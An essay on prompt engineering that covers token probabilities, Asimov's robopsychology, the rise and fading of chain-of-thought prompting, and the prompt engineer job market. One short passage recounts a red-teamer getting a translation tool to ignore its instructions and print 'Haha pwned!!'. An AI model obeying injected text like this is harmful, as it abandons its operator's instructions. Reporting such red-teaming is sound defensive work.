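# Prompt engineering as a job, and whether it amounts to robopsychology

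## Language models, prompts and Asimov's robopsychologist

Prompt engineering is the practice of designing and testing the text given to a language model to make it behave as wanted. A language model is a program that produces text, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a prompt is whatever a person or another program feeds into it. The Oxford English Dictionary's definition, which the encyclopedia article *Prompt engineering* quotes, covers both the activity and "the discipline or profession concerned with this". It is doubtful whether prompt engineering is a profession, since companies began advertising well-paid posts for prompt engineers in 2023 and commentators had declared the job obsolete by 2025.

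Some people compare prompt engineering to robopsychology, the profession Isaac Asimov invented in his robot stories of the 1940s, whose practitioners diagnose robots from their behavior. The jobs seem similar because a prompt engineer works with a machine that answers in English. The engineer cannot predict what the machine will do by examining its internals, and so tries different wordings until it responds as intended. How far the comparison holds depends on what a prompt does to a model and on what Asimov's robopsychologist did in her job.

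### What a prompt does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In Duke University's *Beyond Black Mirror*, the engineer David Carlson describes the fundamental idea as "just to make a prediction of what the next word should be".

To turn probabilities into a reply, software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of 300 tokens takes 300 rounds. The probability of the whole reply is a product with one factor for each round:

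P(reply | prompt) = P(t₁ | prompt) × P(t₂ | prompt, t₁) × P(t₃ | prompt, t₁, t₂) × …

The prompt appears in every factor, so a change to the prompt can change all of them.

Suppose a restaurant wants to sort its reviews, and one of them reads "The food was lovely, but we waited an hour." Someone could ask the model "Is this review positive or negative?" or "Is this review negative or positive?" Most people would call that one question. The model receives two different strings of tokens, and might produce probabilities like these for the first token of its answer (the numbers are invented, and to keep the sums short only three tokens have any chance):

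| First token of the answer | "positive or negative?" | "negative or positive?" |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Positive | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The reordering has lowered the probability of "Negative" by nine percentage points. How much that matters depends on how the software picks a token. Usually it samples, meaning it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the model answers "Negative" in about 50 runs out of 100 with one wording and 41 with the other. Trying each wording a few times would probably not reveal this difference. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level would require close to five hundred runs of each wording.

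The software can also take the most probable token every time, in which case one wording yields "Negative" on every run and the other yields "Positive". A parameter called temperature, T, allows settings between these two methods. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 0.5 that means squaring them, and the chance of "Negative" becomes 0.58 with one wording and 0.39 with the other, which widens the gap from nine percentage points to nineteen. Lowering the temperature makes the labels from each wording more consistent across runs but, in this example, makes the two wordings disagree more. A developer who tests a single wording at the lowest temperature will see the same label every time and could easily mistake that for reliability.

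The first token also affects what follows, because the model computes all later probabilities from text that includes it. After "Negative", the model is likely to continue with a sentence about the hour's wait, and after "Positive", with one about the food.

The context window is the maximum amount of text a model can read at once when it produces its next token. People also use the term for the text itself, which includes the user's question, earlier turns of the conversation, any attached documents, and the reply so far. Text outside the window has no effect on the next token. A chatbot can refer back to the start of a conversation only because the software sends the earlier turns, or a summary of them, through the model again.

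In a commercial product, the context window usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that a developer places before the user's messages. A furniture shop's system prompt might tell the assistant to answer questions about orders, keep to three sentences and never promise a refund. Customers do not normally see this text, but it affects every reply they get, and one edit to it can change the product's behaviour for all of them.

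A prompt can also include worked examples of the task, which is called few-shot prompting. The encyclopedia article *Few shot prompting* gives the example "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →". After two French words with their English equivalents, "dog" is the likely continuation, even though nobody has asked for a translation. Our restaurant could do the same with a handful of reviews and the labels it wants for them. Including one or two mixed reviews might settle the borderline cases more easily than a paragraph of rules.

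### Changing the input and changing the weights

The probabilities for the next token depend on the text in the window and on the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training. A prompt engineer changes only the text.

Training changes θ. In the first phase, the model learns to predict the text in an enormous collection, which makes it good at continuing documents. It is not yet much of an assistant, because a plausible continuation of a question is sometimes a list of further questions. Developers then apply post-training, which changes the weights again to make the model a helpful assistant with a certain character. According to Duke University's article, the systems' creators taught them what a request is and how to try to satisfy it.

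Editing a prompt takes seconds, needs no access to the weights, and does not change the model. Few-shot prompting does not change it either, though it may look like teaching. Once the French words are removed from the window, the model is exactly what it was before. Post-training needs the weights, training examples and a good deal of computing, and it affects every later conversation, including ones that nobody had in mind. The two also interact, which is a problem for anyone who sells expertise in prompts. A wording that works well has been shown to work for one θ. When the developer releases a new model, the same x goes into a different function, and somebody has to test it again.

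Why should wording matter so much when the meaning stays put? François Chollet (2023), in *How I think about LLM prompt engineering*, offers a picture. Chollet, who created the Keras programming library, starts from word2vec, a Google system of 2013 that represented words as points in a space of many dimensions and put words that often occur together close together. Arithmetic on the points turned out to work, although nobody had trained the system to do it:

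V(king) − V(man) + V(woman) = V(queen)

Chollet argues that a large language model holds millions of much more complicated transformations of this kind, which he calls vector programs, and that a prompt is like a search query over them. In a request to rewrite a poem in the style of Shakespeare, the words "rewrite this in the style of" are the key that locates a program, and "Shakespeare" and the poem are its inputs. Because the space of programs is continuous, a request to rephrase the text lyrically locates a nearby program that does almost the same thing. There is no reason to expect the first wording to locate the best program, so the prompt engineer tries others, much as people try different keywords in Google.

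Chollet offers this as one mental model among several, and it is a good one. He also draws the stronger conclusion that if models understood what people told them, the search would be unnecessary, since "rewrite" and "rephrase" convey the same amount of information about the task. I doubt that follows. Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that many more Americans would decline to "allow" speeches against democracy than would "forbid" them, and few people conclude that the respondents did not understand English. A model can be sensitive to wording and still understand a fair amount. How sensitive models are, and to what kinds of change, has to be measured, and Chollet's essay contains no measurements.

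### What Susan Calvin did

Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950) collects stories about Susan Calvin, who earns her doctorate in 2008 and joins United States Robots as a "Robopsychologist". In her studies she has learned to construct robot brains on paper so that she can accurately predict their responses to given stimuli. No prompt engineer can do this for a language model. Calvin's colleagues build three laws into each robot, in order of priority, and she reasons from them. A robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. It must obey human orders, unless they conflict with the First Law. It must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the first two laws.

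The laws first appeared in full in a story without Calvin. *Runaround* (Asimov, 1942) follows two field engineers, Powell and Donovan, on Mercury, where they need selenium to repair the equipment that shields them from the sun. Donovan sends a robot called Speedy to fetch some from a pool seventeen miles away. Five hours later Speedy has not come back, and Donovan's plot of its position shows it circling the pool. When the men get near, it staggers and recites Gilbert and Sullivan.

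Powell asks Donovan to remember the exact words of the order. Donovan told Speedy that they needed selenium, said where it was, and added "Go get it." He didn't express any urgency because the job was routine.

From this, Powell works out the fault. Each law sets up a "potential" of varying strength in the robot's brain. The manufacturer had strengthened the Third Law in this expensive model, while the casual order gave the Second Law an unusually weak potential. Gas that corrodes iron is seeping out near the pool, so the push away from danger grows as Speedy approaches, but the pull of the order does not. At some distance from the pool the two are equal. Speedy retreats if it gets closer than that and advances if it gets farther away, so it circles the pool at that distance.

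The men first try to shift the robot by throwing down oxalic acid, which gives off more of the gas in the heat. Speedy moves off and then drifts back, because they have only moved the point of balance. Powell then succeeds by walking out into the sun and letting himself begin to die, so that the First Law overrides the other two. Afterwards Donovan sends Speedy out again with orders to get the selenium "at all cost", and the robot returns in 42 minutes and 3 seconds.

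This is confounded evidence for what better wording can do, because Donovan also sent Speedy to a different pool, which may have had no gas near it. He cannot know which change worked.

Calvin is more careful. In "Little Lost Robot", first published in 1947 and included in the 1950 book, ordinary robots kept dragging the staff of a research base in space out of mild radiation. The base therefore uses a few robots with a shortened First Law, which forbids them to harm people but doesn't require them to prevent harm. A tired physicist, Gerald Black, swears at one of these, Nestor 10, and tells it "Go lose yourself." It hides in a cargo ship among sixty-two ordinary robots that look exactly like it. All sixty-three deny having worked at the base.

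Like Powell, Calvin wants the exact words, but she also wants the tone of voice. "A word, a gesture, an emphasis may be everything," she tells Black. She then interviews the robots for five hours, asking the same questions in the same neutral manner while a hidden recorder runs. Her colleague Peter Bogert, a mathematician, lists deviations in the robots' wording and graphs their response times. He finds nothing outside the ordinary range.

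So they turn to experiments. A man sits in a chair, a weight drops towards him, and a force beam knocks it aside at the last moment while the robots watch from separate cells. The ordinary robots cannot help leaping forward. Nestor 10 is free to sit still, and Bogert hopes it will at least react slowly the first time. But over ten drops all sixty-three robots leap at normal speeds, because Nestor 10 has copied the others.

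Calvin repeats the drop with electric cables between the robots and the man, and tells the robots that touching the cables would kill them, although a relay would in fact cut the current. Ordinary robots should go to their destruction for the man's sake, while Nestor 10, with its shortened First Law and no orders, should now protect itself and stay put. None of the sixty-three robots moves. In interviews afterward, robot after robot explains that a dead robot could not have saved anybody, and that the idea came up the night before in a conversation among the robots, one of which had an interest in the result.

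For the last attempt, Calvin keeps the robots from talking after their briefing and stops relying on the First Law to tell them apart. Technicians at the base have taught Nestor 10 physics, but the robots from the ship have had no such lessons. Bogert warns each robot that gamma rays, which would kill it, will lie between it and the person in danger, played by Calvin herself. The radiation is actually harmless infrared. The ordinary robots stay where they are because they can detect radiation but can't tell one kind from another, while Nestor 10, which can, gets up and takes two steps.

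Much of this would be acceptable practice in a real laboratory. Calvin standardises her questions and derives a prediction that separates the target from the rest. When a test fails, she finds out why and repairs the design. She also diagnoses Nestor 10 with a superiority complex and concludes that it could not bear to remember that other robots knew less than people did. The infrared test does not establish this, because a robot that recognised safe radiation, and forgot for a moment that the others could not, would have moved in the same way. Asimov confirms her diagnosis by having Nestor 10 announce that it is powerful and intelligent as it closes in on her, which is confirmation that experimenters cannot count on.

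Calvin comes closest to writing a prompt in "Escape!", the next story in the book. Her firm has to put a problem to a machine called The Brain, and the same problem has apparently wrecked a rival's computer because its solution involves human deaths. Calvin has the material divided into small units. Before anyone feeds them in, she tells The Brain not to get excited if a sheet implies death, because "we don't mind", and to stop and hand the sheet back. The Brain hands nothing back and cheerfully offers to build a spaceship. Calvin eventually concludes that her reassurance played down death just enough for the machine to keep working on a solution it would otherwise have rejected. Developers who write system prompts will have seen instructions do more than they intended.

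### The word after Asimov

Some of Asimov's vocabulary became ordinary English. The entry for *robotics* in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction begins with his 1941 story "Liar!" and labels the word as originally science fiction, now general. "Robopsychology" is less widely used, and people who use it mean different things by it.

In *I, Robopsychologist, Part 1*, published in 2012, Andrea Kuszewski claimed "robopsychologist" as her job title. She had been a behaviour therapist for autistic children before she joined Syntience, an AI laboratory in San Francisco, and she defined robopsychology loosely as the study of the personality and behaviour of intelligent machines. Her list of possible duties included helping to design cognitive architectures, dealing with "maladaptive machine behaviors" and inventing therapies for computer-based intelligences. As she describes it, Syntience's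 AI began with no knowledge and learned from books. When it learned more slowly or made errors, the robopsychologist worked out where the process had failed and changed the lesson plan. In today's terms that is much closer to training than to prompting, because it changes what the system has learned, not just what it is currently reading.

Academics have used the word in other ways. Bátfai (2020), in *Hacking with God*, called robopsychology a fictional science and occupation, and wanted to use it to develop artificial general intelligence through an artificial visual language and proof-checking software. Krägeloh, Bharatharaj and colleagues (2022), in *The time is ripe for robopsychology*, looked for an existing branch of psychology that dealt with robots by compiling 127 sub-disciplines and interest groups from a journal's sections, the divisions of the American Psychological Association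 and the titles of academic journals. The list includes aviation psychology and the psychology of religion, but no entry mentions robots.

Krägeloh and colleagues also found competing terms in use, with "robot psychology" mostly meaning the study of robots themselves and "robotic psychology" the study of how people differ in dealing with them. Their own proposal, the psychology "of, for, and by" robots, robotics and AI, is very broad. It includes people's opinions of robots and the possibility that AI will one day do psychology itself, and Calvin's speciality is only a small part of it. Their article came out in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT let a very large number of people put questions to a machine.

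Language models revived the older sense of robopsychology. On 13 September, Roth (2026) wrote in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* that he expected Calvin would "soon have scientists following in her footsteps". Alvin Roth, a Nobel laureate in economics who has spent much of his career on experiments with people, added that experiments on AI psychology need not resemble those on human psychology. Researchers have already been studying language models with behavioural experiments adapted from psychology since 2023, and they call this work machine psychology.

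Roth's example is a study by Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim, who gave language models the trolley problem and similar dilemmas and compared their decisions with those of human subjects. The decisions differed, so the researchers told the models explicitly which moral principles to apply. GPT-3.5 responded to the instructions but often refused to decide. GPT-4 tended to choose the option with the best total outcome, and its choices barely changed when it was told to decide by duties and prohibitions instead. GPT-o3-mini followed that instruction faithfully but would not weigh the two approaches against each other when told to. All three models came from one company, yet they responded differently to instructions. Calvin, by contrast, knew that Nestor 10 differed from the robots around it in one clause of one law and a course in physics.

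The comparison between prompt engineering and Calvin's profession raises three questions. The first is whether people who write prompts for a living work like Calvin, whose tests had predictions and controls, or like Chollet's prompt engineer, who tries keywords until something works.

Another question is whether a language model has traits stable enough for a psychology to describe. Asimov's Nestor 10 was the same robot in the interview room as in the test cell, with the same history and (if Calvin was right) the same vanity. A language model's behavior depends on its weights, the text in its context window and random sampling, and reordering a question may be enough to change it.

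The last question is whether the work is a distinct occupation. Calvin had a doctorate, a title and her own office. But Powell, a field engineer with a broken robot and little time, asked for the exact words of the order and worked out how they had affected the robot. He said "I'm not a robot specialist" while making the diagnosis, which turned out to be correct.

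## "Let's think step by step": a phrase that became a training method

In 2022, researchers found that a language model got several times as many arithmetic problems right when its answer began with the words "Let's think step by step". OpenAI later told developers to leave the phrase out when using its newer models. The case is a good test of how long a prompting skill lasts, because researchers measured the phrase's effect at almost every stage.

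### Showing the model how

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, had 175 billion weights and no special training in arithmetic. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested it on arithmetic problems in plain English, with no worked example in the prompt, with one, or with several. On four-digit addition it was right 4.0% of the time with no example, 14.0% with one and 25.5% with several. Its accuracy on two-digit multiplication rose from 19.8% with no example to 29.2% with several. These scores are now out of date, but at the time they made few-shot prompting look like an easy substitute for training.

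Putting examples in a prompt worked less well on problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion weights, on a collection of grade-school word problems called GSM8K. PaLM solved 17.9% of them when the examples in its prompt paired each question with a bare answer. It solved 56.9% when the researchers gave it eight examples with the working written out, which they called a chain of thought. The previous best was 55%, from a copy of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on such problems and combined with a second model to check its answers.

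One of their test problems concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When the example in the prompt showed only an answer, the model gave 27, which can't be reached by adding and subtracting those three numbers. When the example also showed the working, the model produced 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and gave 9 as the answer.

### Why writing the steps helps

A language model does a fixed amount of computing for each token because the text passes through the same number of layers each time. If the first token of the reply must be the answer, the model has to do the subtraction and the addition in a single pass. If it writes "23 − 20 = 3" first, the 3 becomes part of the input for the next pass, and only an easy addition remains. *The Geometry of Thought* (2026) cites a theoretical result from 2024 that models with a fixed number of layers need written steps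 to solve inherently sequential problems.

The same point in terms of probabilities, where the sum runs over every piece of working the model might write before its answer, including none at all:

P(9 | question) = Σ P(working | question) × P(9 | question, working)

If the examples in the prompt give only answers, the model will almost certainly write no working, and 9 is then unlikely. Examples that show working make the model much more likely to write steps such as "23 − 20 = 3" first, after which 9 is very likely. Writing these steps makes the remaining arithmetic easy, but the prompt hasn't made the model any better at arithmetic.

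Wei and colleagues tested three other possible explanations for the benefit. The first was that the model benefited from producing more tokens before it answered, but when it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation it needed, it did about as well as with no working. The second was that the working helped the model recall relevant knowledge, but the benefit disappeared when they moved the working to after the answer. The third was that only the equation mattered. Writing the equation alone helped on problems of one or two steps but not much on GSM8K, where turning the story into an equation is the hard part. These experiments explain much more than the headline score does. Susan Calvin worked in the same way when she repaired her tests of Nestor 10.

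Models with fewer than about 100 billion weights gained nothing from the technique, because they wrote fluent reasoning that made no sense. On single-step problems, it improved results only a little or made them worse. Somebody also had to write examples that suited the task.

### One sentence instead of eight examples

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, removed the examples from the prompt. After the question, they started the model's answer with "Let's think step by step" and let the model continue. Their software then gave the model the question and its working again, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and took the first number in its output.

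In this design, the phrase opened the model's own reply, although it is often described as an instruction. A model that predicts likely text would naturally follow it with steps.

Adding the phrase raised the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. PaLM improved by similar amounts. Eight worked examples still did better, at 93.0% and 48.7% for text-davinci-002, but they had to match the task. With examples from a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense, the MultiArith score was only 27.0%. The phrase worked unchanged on arithmetic, dates and keeping track of coin flips, though it did not help with common sense.

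Kojima and colleagues also compared sixteen openings on MultiArith. Here are some of them:

| Opening of the answer | Correct |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| No added opening | 17.7% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

The famous phrase beat the single word "First," by eight problems out of 600, which is too few to conclude that it is the better opening. "First," contains no instruction, so its success suggests that starting a list of steps is what matters. The result of requesting an incorrect answer is harder to interpret, because the score was close to neither zero nor 79%. It would have been close to zero if the model had understood and followed the whole instruction, and close to 79% if the model had ignored the second half.

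### Sensible instructions and bonito flakes

Kojima and colleagues took the idea of testing misleading and irrelevant wordings from *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?* (Webson and Pavlick, 2021), which had reported a less reassuring result on a different task. Webson and Pavlick gave a model two sentences and had it decide whether the second followed from the first. They wrote more than thirty templates to place around the sentences. Some contained a sensible question, such as "Are we justified in saying that", followed by the second sentence. Others gave instructions for a different task, such as judging whether the text was about sports. One contained only the remark that stock becomes too strong if bonito flakes boil for more than a few seconds.

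In most of the experiments, they also trained the models on between 4 and 256 examples in the chosen template. Models learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with sensible ones. The largest GPT-3, which saw 16 examples in its prompt and had no extra training, showed the same pattern. Misleading templates gave mixed results, but every model did worse with at least one kind.

With no examples in the prompt, T0++, a model trained on a wide range of written instructions, scored 78% whether the prompt used "Are we justified in saying" or "Is that grammatically correct?" Every sentence in the test was grammatical, so a model that took the grammar question literally would have said yes each time and scored 52.7%.

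The prompts still affected how well the models did. The models did far worse when given only the two sentences. Swapping the answer words, so that "no" stood for "follows" and "yes" for "does not follow", lowered one small model's score by 22 percentage points. When given no examples, T0++ did better on average with sensible templates than with any other kind, which suggests that training on more instructions had made it more sensitive to their meaning.

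Irrelevant text probably failed in the arithmetic experiment because the prompt had to do different things in the two tasks. In the sentence task, the model only had to produce "yes" or "no", and many kinds of text could prompt it to do so. In the arithmetic task, the added words had to change what the model wrote next, and a magic word would not lead it to write out a subtraction.

A prompt engineer's sensible prompt can succeed for reasons that have little to do with its meaning. Someone who wrote a careful question about justification and saw it score 78% would naturally credit the care, but the question about grammar would have scored the same. Explaining why a prompt works requires trying wordings that should fail if the explanation is right. This is close to what the researchers Ari Holtzman and Chenhao Tan later called prompt science.

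### From the prompt into the weights

If a model does better when it writes out its working, its developer can train it to do so without being asked. OpenAI announced such a model, o1, on 12 September 2024. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries things and a reward signal strengthens whatever succeeds. On the AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, while OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o averaged 12%. That gap also reflects everything else OpenAI changed between the two models.

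*DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) gave a cleaner comparison and much more detail. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, began with a model that had completed only the first phase of training, text prediction. It put every problem inside a fixed prompt describing an assistant that reasons first and then answers. The training set-up therefore included a later version of the 2022 trick from the beginning.

For each problem, the software sampled 16 replies. A reply earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping its reasoning inside the right markers. The software then compared each reply with the rest of its group:

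A = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose all 16 replies have the right format and 4 reach the right answer. Counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct reply gets A = 1.73 and each wrong one A = −0.58. Training then changes the weights to make the tokens of the correct replies more probable and those of the wrong ones less so, with limits on how much the model can change at once. Reasoning that tends to end in right answers becomes more common, even though nobody graded the reasoning itself.

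During training, the model's replies grew much longer, and it began to go back over its own steps, often after writing "wait". Its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model was already prompted to reason first when it scored 15.6%, so most of the gain came from learning to reason well, which no prompt wording had achieved.

The finished model, DeepSeek-R1, was still sensitive to prompts. DeepSeek-AI reported that few-shot prompting consistently made it perform worse, and recommended describing the problem directly and specifying the format of the answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning best practices*, a guide to o1 and its successors, says that asking these models to "think step by step" is unnecessary and can sometimes hinder them. OpenAI now files that guide under "Legacy APIs".

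### What the phrase still adds

Lennart Meincke, Ethan Mollick, Lilach Mollick and Dan Shapiro, who ran a series of prompting experiments at the Wharton School, measured the remaining benefit of asking for a chain of thought in a 2025 report subtitled *The decreasing value of chain of thought in prompting*. They ran each question 25 times. According to a summary by Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, the request helped models without built-in reasoning, especially older or smaller ones, and made a negligible difference to reasoning models.

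Step-by-step reasoning also takes time, roughly in proportion to its length. Ariel and colleagues print replies from one open model to a problem that requires dividing 10 by two-thirds. The reply with step-by-step reasoning took 218 tokens and was correct. When their software cut the model off almost immediately, the reply took 12 tokens and was wrong. A reply about 18 times as long is worthwhile if the extra reasoning makes the answer right, but not if the model would have reasoned anyway.

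In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026), Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues repeated the original comparison on GSM8K with three small models from 2024. The table below lists their results after those of Kojima and colleagues. The last column gives the share of each model's errors that the phrase removed, since a model that already gets 88.6% right has little room to improve.

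| Model | Without the phrase | With it | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 (2022) | 10.4% | 40.7% | 30.3 | 34% |
| PaLM 540B (2022) | 12.5% | 43.0% | 30.5 | 35% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 67.3% | 81.4% | 14.1 | 43% |
| Mathstral-7B (2024) | 83.8% | 86.1% | 2.3 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 88.6% | 90.9% | 2.3 | 20% |

The phrase still helped all three newer models, and for Llama it removed a larger share of errors than it had in 2022. Llama sometimes gives an answer first and reasons afterwards. On a problem about mixing fruit drinks, it first answered 16 litres, reached the correct figure of 15 in its working, and then gave a wrong final answer. Mathstral, which its developer had tuned for mathematics, wrote out the steps first and got 15.

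With worked examples from GSM8K in its prompt, Mathstral never scored above 74.2%, almost ten points below its score with the question alone. Pushkin and colleagues suggest that imitating somebody else's style and format distracts a model that already has a good method. They also predict that letting models answer freely will eventually work better than prompting them with phrases like "Let's think step by step", but this has not yet happened in their own data.

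Part of the fall from 30 points to 2 in the table comes from a change in what the researchers were comparing. In their test without the phrase, Kojima and colleagues ended the prompt with words such as "The answer is", so the model had to answer immediately. Pushkin and colleagues gave the newer models only the question and let them respond freely, and the models often wrote out a chain of thought.

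Ariel and colleagues measured how much this matters. In November 2026 they reported on 36 models, each tested under three conditions. In the first, the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. In the second, it asked for only the final answer. In the third, the software wrote the beginning of the answer and stopped the model after at most 16 more tokens, which left no room to write out any reasoning.

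The most accurate of the 36 was Qwen4-Max, a commercial model from the Chinese company Alibaba, which the researchers ran with its reasoning mode off. On 398 competition problems, the step-by-step prompt beat the polite request for an answer by 2.7 points and the forced answer by 16.0. When they asked Qwen4-Max for the answer alone, it still wrote a long reply to 79% of the problems.

So strong models still benefit a lot from written reasoning, but asking them for it makes little difference. The forced condition is an imperfect measure, because supplying part of a model's answer and cutting it short can hurt some models' performance for other reasons. But 16 of the 20 published comparisons that Ariel and colleagues examined, including the Wharton report, did nothing to stop the model from reasoning in the "direct" condition. Those comparisons are good evidence about whether to type the phrase,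 but not about whether reasoning helps.

In some applications, the difficulty now is getting the model to stop showing its working. Ariel and colleagues told 29 open models not to show any "under any circumstances", and a third of the replies were still long. Giving the models five examples with bare answers worked much better, cutting the share of long replies on GSM8K from 43.7% to 4.0%, but accuracy fell by 5.7 points. In 2020, people used examples of that kind to improve GPT-3's arithmetic.

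### How long the skill lasted

Someone who learned the phrase from Kojima and colleagues' paper in May 2022 had a large advantage on reasoning problems for twenty-eight months, until OpenAI released o1. A smaller advantage lasted longer on models without built-in reasoning. The trick can still be useful where a developer has turned reasoning off to save time. The Decoder's *OpenAI publishes prompting guide for GPT-5.1* describes such a mode, in which OpenAI suggested telling the model that it "MUST plan extensively" before using a tool. By 2026 OpenAI was phasing out the option to turn reasoning off in its top models, and GPT-6 Astra does not have it.

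Newer advice is moving away from telling models how to think. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends shorter prompts that describe the desired outcome over prompts that prescribe a process. OpenAI also offers a command that has its coding agent, Codex, apply the recommended changes to an existing project, so Codex can do some of the work of updating old prompts without a prompt engineer. OpenAI's *Model guidance* presents its suggested prompts for the GPT-6 family as responses to behaviour the company observed in GPT-6 Astra, so developers have little reason to expect them to suit the next model.

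"Let's think step by step" was unusually easy for developers to build into a model. It was the same for every user and every problem, so they could build it in once, and training could improve on it because a program can check answers in mathematics. Neither is true of a furniture shop's refund rule. OpenAI cannot train a model to know what the shop wants, so somebody at the shop will still have to write the rule down and check that the assistant follows it. The prompting skills most at risk are the ones that work for everyone, which are also the easiest to teach in a course or a list of tips.

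## The prompt engineer's job, from Anthropic's 2023 advertisement to 2026

Albert Phelps became a full-time prompt engineer at the consultancy Accenture in October 2021, seven months before Kojima and colleagues published "Let's think step by step". He had studied history at university and then worked for banks, handling complaints and checking compliance, until he read about GPT-3 and started asking it questions about regulation.

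Phelps described the job in the World Economic Forum's *Q&A with Albert Phelps*. A client might want a model to comment on an earnings report as an analyst would. Phelps worked out how to test whether the model had done this correctly, then wrote a prompt and revised it. He began with instructions alone, and if the model did one part of the task badly, he added an example of that part. He kept prompts short because clients paid by the token. He also needed to know the subject well enough to catch the model's mistakes.

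Phelps especially liked selection-inference, a technique DeepMind researchers published in 2022. The prompt tells the model to pick out the relevant passages first, then draw a conclusion from them. Suppose a bank's AI assistant gives a customer the wrong deadline for a complaint. If the model picked out the wrong rule, Phelps would work on the selection step. Otherwise, he would work on the reasoning. This is closer to Susan Calvin's method than to trying keywords, as long as the model's conclusion depends on the passages it picked.

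Phelps said in the Los Angeles Times' *$335,000 pay offered for ‘AI whisperer’ jobs in red-hot market* (2023) that a typical day involved five prompts and about fifty interactions with ChatGPT. That is about ten interactions per prompt, which is enough to identify a prompt that usually fails but far too few to choose between two that usually work.

According to The Washington Post's *Have you heard of an AI whisperer* (2023), Riley Goodside had a computer science degree and had worked as a data scientist for dating apps before he left to experiment with GPT-3. Some of his prompts attracted attention online, and Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, hired him in December 2022. He advised implanting the phrase "think step by step" as a false memory of the last thing the model had said. Kojima and colleagues had done much the same by starting the model's reply with the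 phrase.

By the following summer, much of Goodside's work was attacking models. He told Albergotti (2023), in *What does an AI prompt engineer actually do?*, that developers paid Scale to find weak spots in their systems. He had already shown how easy this could be by getting an English-to-French translation tool to ignore its instructions and print "Haha pwned!!" Goodside didn't take the word "engineer" very seriously. He explained that people in technology also use it as a joke, much as Subway calls its staff sandwich artists, and that the practice got its name because people tried many prompts and kept whichever worked best.

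Phelps and Goodside, two of the first people with the title, had rather different jobs. Phelps made models useful to banks, while Goodside prompted them into unwanted behavior so that their developers could correct it.

### Prompt engineer and librarian

In early 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, advertised for a "Prompt Engineer and Librarian" in San Francisco. Thier reported a salary of $175,000 to $335,000 in *Someone with a ‘hacker spirit’ can earn over $300,000* (2023). Applicants had to experiment with Claude and show that they could get complex behaviour from a series of well-crafted prompts.

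Anthropic raised the salary range to $250,000–$375,000 in a later version of the advertisement, *Prompt Engineer & Librarian*. It described instructing large language models (LLMs) as "a hybrid between programming, instructing, and teaching", and admitted that the post was "a bit hard to hire for" because the field was arguably less than two years old. Applicants now had to submit a project they were proud of, ideally a clever arrangement of prompts or "a systematic evaluation of an LLM's behavior". They also needed a firm grasp of Python, contrary to the popular idea that the job required only skill with words.

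The librarian's half of the job was to find which prompts worked, test them, and collect them in a library customers could search. The new hire would also write tutorials and advise large companies. The library would make prompt engineers less necessary, because any customer could copy a technique from it.

The top of Anthropic's range became the headline figure for the whole occupation, but other employers paid less. The Los Angeles Times found Klarity, a Californian company that automates document review, offering up to $230,000 for a machine learning engineer who could also write prompts. A recruiter at the staffing firm Hays said that British salaries started at £40,000, although some of his candidates wanted £200,000 to £300,000. Boston Children's Hospital and the London law firm Mishcon de Reya were also recruiting. The best-paid posts often went to people with doctorates in machine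 learning or ethics, or to founders of AI companies, who could presumably have earned good salaries under other job titles.

### How many jobs there were

There were never many advertisements for prompt engineers. SiliconANGLE's *It won't be long before we are all chatbot prompt engineers* (2023) reported 13 openings on Indeed and 282 on LinkedIn in July 2023, most of them from a single recruiter, Crossover.

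That is hard to reconcile with a survey by the consultancy McKinsey (2023), in which 7% of respondents at organisations that had adopted AI said they were already hiring prompt engineers. Perhaps many of them meant people who would write prompts as part of another job.

Prompt engineering had sceptics before the boom ended. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in 2022 that people would not be doing it in five years. In the Washington Post's article of February 2023, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School, who later helped run the Wharton prompting experiments, doubted that a job built on "hoarded incantations" would survive. In May, the World Economic Forum called prompt engineering the top new job of the year, according to CFO Brew's *So long, prompt engineers* (2023), which described the skill as "already old news" on 1 August.

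The wider press picked up the story in the spring of 2025. Fore (2025), in *This six-figure role was predicted to be the next big thing*, declared the title obsolete because newer AI models interpreted prompts better and could ask for clarification. His main source, Allison Shrivastava, an economist at the job site Indeed, was more careful, calling prompt engineering a useful skill but "not an entire title". TechSpot, summarising a report in Fast Company, quoted her as not seeing it "as a standalone job title". She was describing a title that employers had rarely used in the first place, rather than a profession that AI had destroyed.

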